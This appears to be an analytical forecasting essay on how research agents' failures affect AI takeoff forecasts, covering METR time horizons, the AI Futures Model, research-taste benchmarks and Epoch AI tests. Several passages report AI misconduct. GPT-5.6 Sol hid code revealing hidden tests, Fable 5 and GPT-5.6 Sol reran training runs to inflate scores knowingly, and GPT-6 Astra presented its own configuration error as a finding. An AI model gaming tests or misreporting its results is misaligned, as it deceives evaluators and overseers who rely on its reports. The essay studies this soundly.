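| Shortens the task horizon | Length of task that a model completes at a given success rate | Success falls sooner as tasks get longer |
| Lowers the value per experiment | Research taste | Agents learn less than humans from the same number of experiments |
| Leaves a step to humans | Share of research tasks automated | More agents don't remove the need for a person |
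| Wastes experiment compute | Compute left for useful experiments | Agents run experiments that could not change any decision |
| Weakens the feedback from capability to research | Elasticity of research effort to AI capability | Better models add little to research because they still fail in this way |

When an agent rejects a good hypothesis too early, the failure is hard to classify because it fits every row. It makes a long project fail, which shortens the horizon. The agent learns little from the weak test that led it to reject the hypothesis, so the value per experiment is low. A human may have to decide when to drop an idea. The agent spends its remaining compute on a worse idea. If the next model makes the same mistake, its greater capability adds less to research.

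A forecaster who uses all the rows will count one loss several times. Suppose that premature rejection halves what a company's agents discover, and that discoveries are proportional to each number in the model. Halving the value per experiment accounts for the whole loss. If the forecaster also halves the useful compute because the experiments went to the wrong ideas, modelled output falls to a quarter. If they then halve a third number to account for the human judgment that the agents seem to need, it falls to an eighth.

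One way to choose between the routes is to ask what would happen if the company ran more agents. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, studied a similar failure in agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. These agents often follow one lead before comparing it with others. In one test, a single search with the model Qwen3.5-122B answered 46.7% of the questions correctly. Running five searches and keeping the answer with the highest stated confidence raised this to 58.3%, and starting each search from a different hypothesis raised it to 60%. Extra runs recovered much of the loss, so this failure mainly lowered the value of each run and did not leave a step that only a human could do.

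Research could turn out differently, because extra runs recover little when they all reach the same method, as they did on one ResearchGym task. For the shadow evaluations, value per experiment is probably the best starting point, because the agents proposed reasonable hypotheses and could run the experiments but learned too little from weak tests. The wasted compute then needs no separate entry. If fresh agents also rejected the same good ideas, the forecaster should move the loss from value per experiment to the share of work left to humans.

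Double counting can also happen before the forecaster makes any adjustment. A task horizon measured on agents that give up too early already includes the effect of giving up. The same is true of surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic staff that Claude made them about four times as productive, but think it is too high. Even so, the staff presumably allowed for the failures they noticed, so a forecaster who uses their estimate should adjust only for the failures they missed.

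Zhou and colleagues usefully separate causes from consequences by labelling each failed run with the earliest stage at which the error became impossible to recover from. By this rule, about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, began while the agent was still exploring. On another benchmark, GAIA, only about 6% did, and more of the failures came when the agent combined its evidence into an answer. By the same rule, the failure in the Personas run might have begun with the early rejection of the main idea, and the narrower hypotheses and added caveats would be consequences. But removing the earliest error doesn't guarantee success, because it may expose the next one. An agent that kept its best hypothesis might still have tested it on text it had written itself.

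### Why a longer list doesn't mean a worse agent

Kirgis and colleagues list five failure modes, Trehan and Chopra six, and Fei and colleagues 45. The counts differ largely because each group divides the same behaviour more or less finely. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover scientific findings, classifies running experiments on very few samples as "laziness", while Kirgis and colleagues treat it as part of poor judgment. Fei and colleagues divide failures of self-review into six patterns, but they trace most of their list to one missing ability, that of checking results and changing course when they don't hold up. A model that assigned a fixed penalty to each item would forecast a much slower takeoff from the list of 45 than from the list of five, even if both described the same agent.

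An agent's score doesn't reliably show how serious its failure was. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, the agent found the right research design in a published paper, said the design could be replicated, and then used a measure of its own. It received full marks because its conclusion happened to point in the right direction. Another agent did competent work in computational chemistry but left two pairs of brackets out of its results file, so the grading program couldn't read the file and gave it zero. A simple format check would have caught the missing brackets, so this failure would cost a company almost nothing.

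## Task horizons: what the trend measures and where it leads

The task horizon has the longest record of measurements of any number that a failure can change. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent that keeps patching a hopeless approach fails more of the long tasks, so its horizon is shorter than its coding skill alone would allow. Forecasters extend the trend in horizons to estimate when AI could take over the coding in AI research. Given this trend, the shadow evaluations can be read optimistically, as a sign that the two papers were simply too long as tasks for the models of mid-2026.

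### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its current measurements, explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to finish as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores the attempts. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

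METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results. The curve amounts to this formula:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so they equal 1 when t equals h. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so if k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

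A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster. Nor can an agent with this horizon necessarily do two days of a staff engineer's job, because the people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knows the project would need less time for the same task.

### The trend and its latest figures

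In March 2025, METR reported that the task horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, but shortened the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and the estimate since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

Part of that change came from the tasks. The revision lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The table gives Time Horizon 1.1 estimates for several models, including a figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses.

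| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a task horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

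Six months later, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Extending the long-run seven-month trend in January would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, which proved too low within a year.

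### Why METR ran out of long tasks

METR noted in its progress report for February 2026 that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the others. Measuring another of these tasks means paying a professional for at least a full day, and a failed attempt gives no completion time.

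When a model passes most of the long tasks, its fitted success curve crosses 50% at a task length longer than nearly all the tasks tested. The estimated horizon then depends on a handful of results and is very sensitive to small choices in the analysis. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less.

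The time horizon estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also wrote one of the rejected papers, depends heavily on how cheating is counted. The model often cheated, for example by hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, which is the usual rule. Discarding the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), but removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

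The November tasks extend the range, but their human times are also mostly estimates. Errors in those times may affect the estimated horizons more than the rate at which they grow. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time.

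### A constant failure rate

To see how a failure such as poor backtracking would affect the horizon, a forecaster needs some account of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple one in 2025. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every hour of a task, counted in human working time. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

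P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. Its success rate is 2^(−t/h), where t is the task length and h is the horizon. The rate is 80% when tasks are 0.32 times the horizon, or about five hours long. For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to be shorter than 14 minutes.

Agents also repair some of their errors. Let λ be the number of errors per hour and r the share from which the agent recovers. Only the remaining errors are fatal, so the fatal rate is λ(1 − r), and the horizon becomes:

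h = ln 2 / [λ(1 − r)]

An agent that recovers from a fraction r of its errors has a horizon 1/(1 − r) times as long as that of an agent that never recovers. Recovering from half its errors doubles the horizon, and recovering from nine in ten multiplies it by ten. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the horizon five times as long, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. At one doubling every 105 days, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress.

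This lets forecasters account for backtracking directly. Like d in the loss formula, r excludes errors that the agent notices but doesn't repair.

The measured trend already includes whatever models have learned about recovering from errors. A forecaster who extends the trend should therefore add a gain for better backtracking only if recovery starts to improve faster than it has so far.

### Is the failure rate really constant?

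Ord's formula describes METR's original results fairly well with only one number per AI model. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, but this doesn't favour either formula. Ord's fixes the ratio between the two horizons at 0.32, and the S-shaped curve also keeps the ratio fixed if k stays the same.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide a better test. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes under the older estimate. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors struck at random at one constant rate, its chance of success on these tasks would be between 40% and 63%. With six attempts per task, it would succeed every time on at most about 6% of tasks and fail every time on at most about 5%.

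So most of the variation lies between tasks. GPT-5 can do some two-hour tasks reliably and can't do others at all, presumably because they require something it lacks. The recovery formula suits the third of tasks with mixed results, where an agent sometimes goes wrong and might recover. On tasks the agent always fails, starting again more readily won't help unless something about the new attempt is different.

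OpenAI's data on its own staff's work also suggest that agents succeed on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report by OpenAI, measures how coding agents affect the company's research. Agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take humans two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The author and investor Ramez Naam analyses the same report in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Faisal gives Naam's adjusted estimate of the 80% horizon as 16 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with that horizon would succeed on only about 8% of three-hour tasks, less than a fifth of the observed rate.

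A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern. The agent fails some short tasks immediately, which lowers the 80% horizon, while some long tasks contain nothing difficult. For work of this kind, 0.32 is too high a ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Fitting the S-shaped curve to the two OpenAI figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, and the 80% horizon is about 0.11 times that.

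### The extrapolator's reply to the rejected papers

Someone who trusts the trend could argue that task length alone explains the two rejections. Suppose a conference paper takes a skilled researcher 500 hours, or about three months, and the agent's horizon is 16 hours. With a constant failure rate, the agent's chance of success is about one in 2.5 billion. With the S-shaped curve, it is 3% if k is 1, so failure was likely under either assumption.

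The horizon must double about five times to grow from 16 hours to 500. Two paces are plausible. This growth would take about 17 months at 105 days per doubling, which lies between METR's estimates from 2024 and from 2023, or about 35 months at the long-run pace of seven months per doubling. These times are for a 50% chance of success. If the failure rate is constant, an 80% chance requires another 1.6 doublings, which extends the times to about 23 and 46 months.

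The 500-hour figure is a guess, but an error in it has a limited effect on the forecast because a paper that takes twice as long requires only one more doubling of the time horizon. The figure may also be too high, since METR doesn't treat work as one long task if people could easily divide it into independent pieces, and many of the experiments in a paper can run side by side. If the longest indivisible part takes 100 hours, the time horizon would reach that length in nine months at the faster pace.

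It is less clear that length caused the failures. If errors occurred at random over a long project, they should have ruined the engineering as often as the research decisions. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' engineering held up for six days, but both agents stopped exploring within the first fourteen hours. Agents do several hours of human work in one hour, so in human terms these decisions did not come at the very start. Still, the agents seem to have had a long horizon for engineering and a much shorter one for judging ideas, and a single horizon figure averages the two.

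The starting figure of 16 hours is also uncertain, and it belongs to Claude Mythos Preview rather than to either model that wrote the papers. An error by a factor of 2.3 moves the date by about four months at the faster pace and by more than eight at the slower one. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, which is almost as large as the gap between 16 and 500 hours. If the failure rate is constant, even a 270-hour horizon would give only a 28% chance of success on a 500-hour paper, so the rejection of its one paper is consistent with all three estimates. If the starting figure is instead the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, 3.6 doublings remain, which would take 13 months at the faster pace.

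*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models, Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

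The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which probably explains part of the apparent speed-up. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon doubled roughly every four months entirely above that stretch, growing from two hours with o3 in April 2025 to about twelve with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The evidence therefore reasonably supports the extrapolator's faster pace for tasks that a program can score.

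### Whether the trend carries over to open-ended work

Writing a research paper differs from the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. METR acknowledges that those tasks are much cleaner than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. It has also measured horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differ greatly in length. Someone extrapolating the trend can take this as support, because if horizons for research start lower but grow at the same pace, agents will still reach a given horizon, only later.

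The fit to OpenAI's figures gives a rough idea of the delay. Starting from a little over two hours, the horizon must double nearly eight times to reach a 500-hour paper. That would take about 27 months if each doubling takes 105 days, or 54 months if each takes seven months, compared with 17 and 35 months in the original reply.

Naam doubts that horizons for open-ended work are growing as fast as the METR trend. He estimates that METR-based 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real research tasks and 41 times as long as those at Google. He also estimates that the real horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If horizons for open-ended work doubled only once a year, the eight doublings would take almost eight years.

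Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap. He infers the METR-based horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and does not compare the same agents on both kinds of task. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need only 16 minutes for a task that would take METR's contractors much longer. If some delegated tasks were impossible for anyone, the 80% horizon would fall the most. For example, if 15% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% to reach 50%. A few months of data from one company are also too little to establish a growth rate.

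Models still fall short on direct tests of judgment, but they show some improvement. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal says that every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar" for evaluation design, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". The new report contains too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time yet.

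Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI. The organisation tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The extrapolator is right that two rejections in 2026 are weak evidence about 2028. But the 17-month estimate assumes that agents' horizon on open-ended research starts at the same length as their horizon on scored tasks and grows as fast. The evidence contradicts the first assumption, and growth on open-ended research has barely been measured, so 17 months is better treated as an early date than as a central estimate.

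### From the trend to the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses horizons more narrowly, in the first stage of its AI Futures Model, to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

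The original method has four steps:

1. The forecaster estimates the current horizon and its doubling time.
2. The model converts the doubling time into the amount of effective compute that a doubling now requires.
3. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
4. The model adds up the effective compute for all the remaining doublings and calculates when the leading company will have it.

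Extrapolating the trend requires judgment at several points. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, partly because Time Horizon 1.1 showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He could not have determined by measurement which figure was right, and Lifland and colleagues later acknowledged that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

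Failures of research judgment have a limited effect on this stage because an Automated Coder doesn't have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. Poor backtracking and instruction drift matter more because they also spoil long coding projects. They affect the forecast date by changing the current horizon, the pace of improvement, or, if a company would tolerate fewer failures, the required horizon.

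### The dispute over the shape of the curve

The model allows horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less effective compute than the one before. The main argument given for this is that steady doubling would never produce an infinite horizon, which an AI would have if it were at least as reliable as skilled humans on tasks of any length. If such an AI is possible at some finite level of capability, the horizon must reach infinity at that level. A second argument is that each doubling may require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project, whereas going from one hour to two may require learning to plan.

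The choice greatly affects the waiting time for the Automated Coder. Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows at a steady rate. The waiting times are then as follows.

| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 29 months | 21 months |
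| Three years of work (6,000 hours) | 35 months | 24 months |

With the shrinking doublings, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized the use of this kind of curve in the *AI 2027* timelines model, the predecessor of the AI Futures Model. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches infinity after ten times the length of the first doubling, regardless of where it starts. The measured horizon therefore has little influence on the forecast. In the example above, dividing the starting horizon by 60, from hours to minutes, delays a one-year horizon by about 9 months if doubling times shrink and by 24 months if they stay constant. titotal also argued that neither the historical data nor the modelers' reasoning gave enough support to a curve with such drastic consequences.

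The authors accepted some corrections to the model but defended the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth, mainly with the argument about infinite horizons. They treated it as one of several possibilities and gave substantial weight to steady exponential growth.

Their argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upward if AI comes to match humans on tasks of every length. It doesn't show that the bend begins before the horizon reaches one year, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. The data are also inconclusive. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The faster doubling since 2024 might be the start of a bend or a single change to a faster exponential, and Fithian's easy stretch explains part of it.

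Under the recovery formula, the two sides would have to disagree about how r, the share of errors an agent recovers from, changes between generations of models. If r rises by 0.1 per generation from 0.5 to 0.9, the horizon goes from 2 times its level without recovery to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 times, and it becomes infinite when r reaches 1. If each generation instead halves the share of errors it can't recover from, the horizon doubles each time. We would learn more about the shape of the curve from measuring r over several generations than from adding a few more points to METR's chart, but nobody has published such measurements for research agents.

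Lifland and colleagues now list the disagreement over the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from horizons. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Their method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, they would work 5 times as fast after three doublings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, have since moved their forecasts earlier because of a separate estimate of how much AI progress at Anthropic has sped up.

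Uplift is measured on real projects, so it already includes the time engineers lose when an agent ignores an instruction or persists with a broken design. But it is hard to measure. Extrapolating it also avoids the dispute about horizons but requires a new assumption about how quickly the speed-up will grow.

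## Research taste as a quantity

Task horizons and coding uplift can inform a forecast up to the Automated Coder, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth coding. That skill is research taste, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The AI Futures Model quantifies it as the value gained per experiment. Once code stops being scarce, an AI company's progress depends heavily on how much it learns from its limited experiment compute, so the rest of the takeoff forecast is very sensitive to how fast AI's research taste improves.

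### What counts as taste

A researcher uses taste to choose experiments before anyone knows the results. Reviewing a finished paper is a different skill, because the reviewer already has the results. Taste also differs from execution. *rTaste* (2026), a test of research agents, points out that an agent uses its budget poorly if it proposes experiments with predictable results or is confidently wrong about what they will show, even if it runs every one correctly. Having ideas is not enough either, because a list of twenty hypotheses can contain the best one without showing which deserves a week of compute.

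The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped reasonable hypotheses after weak tests, so by this definition they lacked one part of taste, learning from results. But nobody knows whether those hypotheses would have worked.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case where the answer was known. Epoch AI's InnovationEval asks agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen that paper in training, tried to implement its method, which was the right idea, but gave up after several negative experiments. The implementation may have been faulty, which would be a failure of execution, but a researcher with good taste would have suspected the implementation before the method.

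A negative result from a weak test is only weak evidence against a hypothesis. Suppose 30% of an agent's hypotheses are good, and a small experiment gives a positive result for 40% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. After a negative result, the chance that a hypothesis is good falls from 30% to 22%. A larger experiment that detects 90% of good hypotheses, with the same false-positive rate, would lower it to 5%. An agent that drops every hypothesis after one negative result keeps 40% of its good ones with the small experiment and 90% with the large one.

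The larger tests are 2.25 times as valuable per experiment, but if they use twice as much compute, they are only about 12% more valuable per unit of compute. A measurement of taste therefore has to hold compute per experiment fixed, and value per unit of compute is the more useful figure for a company short of compute.

Agents waste some experiments for reasons unrelated to research taste. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and both transcripts show that the agents knew this would inflate their results, so better judgment about experiments would not have prevented it.

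### A human scale for AI taste

The AI Futures Model gives the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. It assumes a lognormal distribution between and beyond these points:

T = 3.7^(z/3.1)

Here T is taste and z is the number of standard deviations above the median researcher. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a z of 3.1, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The same scale applies to AI systems, whose z rises by a fixed amount with every doubling of effective compute.

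Taste then enters the Jones equation as a multiplier:

dA/dt = T × X × A^(1−β)

X is experiment throughput, which combines coding labour with experiment compute. Doubling T doubles the rate at which algorithms improve. Doubling the number of chips for experiments multiplies that rate by at most 1.57, because the model raises experiment compute to the power of 0.65. The gain is smaller if the company is short of coding labour.

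Measuring people and AI on one scale of research taste makes it easy to include the failures of research agents in a forecast. If weak tests halve what an agent learns from its compute, its taste is half what it would otherwise be, or about 1.6 standard deviations lower. This delays the forecast takeoff by the time AI needs to double its taste once. A failure that persists as models improve may cause a longer delay, because it can also lengthen every later doubling.

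### From Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher

The model's second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can fully automate AI research and whose research taste matches the top human researcher's. How long this stage takes depends mostly on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is at the start, and how quickly that taste improves.

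During this stage, AI replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds, and T is the average taste of the remaining humans and the AIs. T rises slowly at first. On the lognormal scale, an AI with median taste raises T by only 12%, because it improves on the lower half of the staff. An AI one standard deviation above the median raises T by 46%, and one that matches the top researcher multiplies T by 3.4. Going from median to top takes about 1.9 doublings of the AI's taste.

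An average is a crude description of a research organisation, because a few people with excellent taste may set the direction for hundreds of others. If so, an AI with median taste would add even less than 12%, and most of the gain would come when AI surpassed the people in charge. The average also leaves out what a human and an AI could achieve by correcting each other's judgment, which would make some of the gain come sooner.

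### When taste alone speeds up progress

In the third stage, humans no longer contribute to the research, and the question is whether AI improves itself faster and faster. One milestone in this stage, measured on the same scale as before, is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice as far above the top human as the top human is above the median. That puts it 9.3 standard deviations above the median, and the formula gives it about 51 times the median researcher's taste.

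More coding labour matters little by then, because experiment compute limits how much of it the company can use. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from what its authors call a taste-only singularity, in which better taste is enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the one before. To see when this happens, hold experiment throughput and training compute constant. Effective compute then grows only as fast as algorithmic efficiency. Let m be the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute. T is then proportional to A^m, and the Jones equation gives:

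growth rate of A ∝ A^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, growth speeds up as algorithms improve. If m is smaller, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than taste improves, and growth slows unless the company adds compute.

With Davidson's estimate of 0.8 for β, each doubling of efficiency takes 23% longer than the last if m is 0.5, and 13% less time if m is 1. In the latter case, if the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. The model prevents this by capping taste and efficiency.

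When the AI Futures Project published the model in December 2025, Eli Lifland's parameters gave a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity. The median simulation took five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The model defines superintelligence by a similar doubling of the gap between the best humans and the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's own median estimate was two years, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

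Few of the model's inputs are measurements. Past algorithmic progress gives some evidence about β. A survey supports the assumption that each standard deviation raises taste by the same proportion, but it had only twelve respondents and gives no information about taste beyond the human range. Estimates of how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour range from 2 to 201 times. The forecasters used judgment to set the taste of an Automated Coder and the rate at which AI's taste improves, and the result depends heavily on that rate.

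### Choosing ideas

Two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto show why the quality of an idea is hard to judge in advance. In the first, from 2024, more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas and reviewed them alongside AI ideas, without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible.

In the 2025 follow-up study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. After this work, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Because people carried out every idea, the drop can't be explained by poor execution by AI, and the AI's ideas had looked better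 than they were. But the ideas came from a 2024 model, and a comparison at one point in time can't show how fast AI is improving.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a much larger sample but runs no experiments. Six models read the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The benchmark compares these with the work those communities published in 2026. The proposals reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that researchers cited and 18% at matching their ideas. The models could find the tasks and methods that interested a community but rarely proposed the specific approaches it pursued.

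This benchmark scores proposals by their agreement with the field. A brilliant proposal would score nothing if nobody else had thought of it, while a fashionable dead end would score well. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that the proposals had 18% of the value of human research. The score does fit the pattern in the shadow evaluations, where the agents' starting points were better than the work they developed from them.

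AI can do well at a narrower kind of choice, forecasting which research ideas will do better on public leaderboards. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained to do this matched or beat frontier models, which suggests that training can improve at least this part of taste. The study covers only natural language processing and doesn't show whether an agent that used the forecasts to choose its next project would do better research.

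### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's tests cover more of what a researcher does. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

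In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra failed to learn from its results. It set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who looked at the empty answers would have raised the limit and repeated the test.

Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard when Hong tested them. The average scores from such tests don't form a reliable trend. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the average excludes work that AI can already do. The tasks also involve writing and graphic design, so the scores don't measure research judgment alone. And meeting 65% of the standards doesn't make a model worth 65% of a researcher, since Epoch AI would reject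 or revise all of this work if an employee submitted it.

### A direct measurement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to measuring taste as the AI Futures Model defines it. The model under test is given a research problem, and it designs experiments and interprets the results but does not write code. To keep coding skill out of the score, a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment on a single GPU and reports the results without conclusions or advice.

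The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to direct the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

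The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 GPU hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The model reaches the score in half the time on the same hardware, which is what doubling T would do in the AI Futures Model. Jaffe and Sherburn also compare the final scores, regardless of how much compute each run used.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert |
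|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Until December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). At that pace, AI would go from median to top human taste in less than six months, compared with 26 months at the earlier pace.

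The final scores show no such change and have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can differ this much because improvements usually become harder to find towards the end of a run. A model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score much earlier in the run. The multiplier is the better guide if research consists of many problems where known methods can still improve results. If progress depends on results those methods can't reach, the slower trend in final scores is more relevant.

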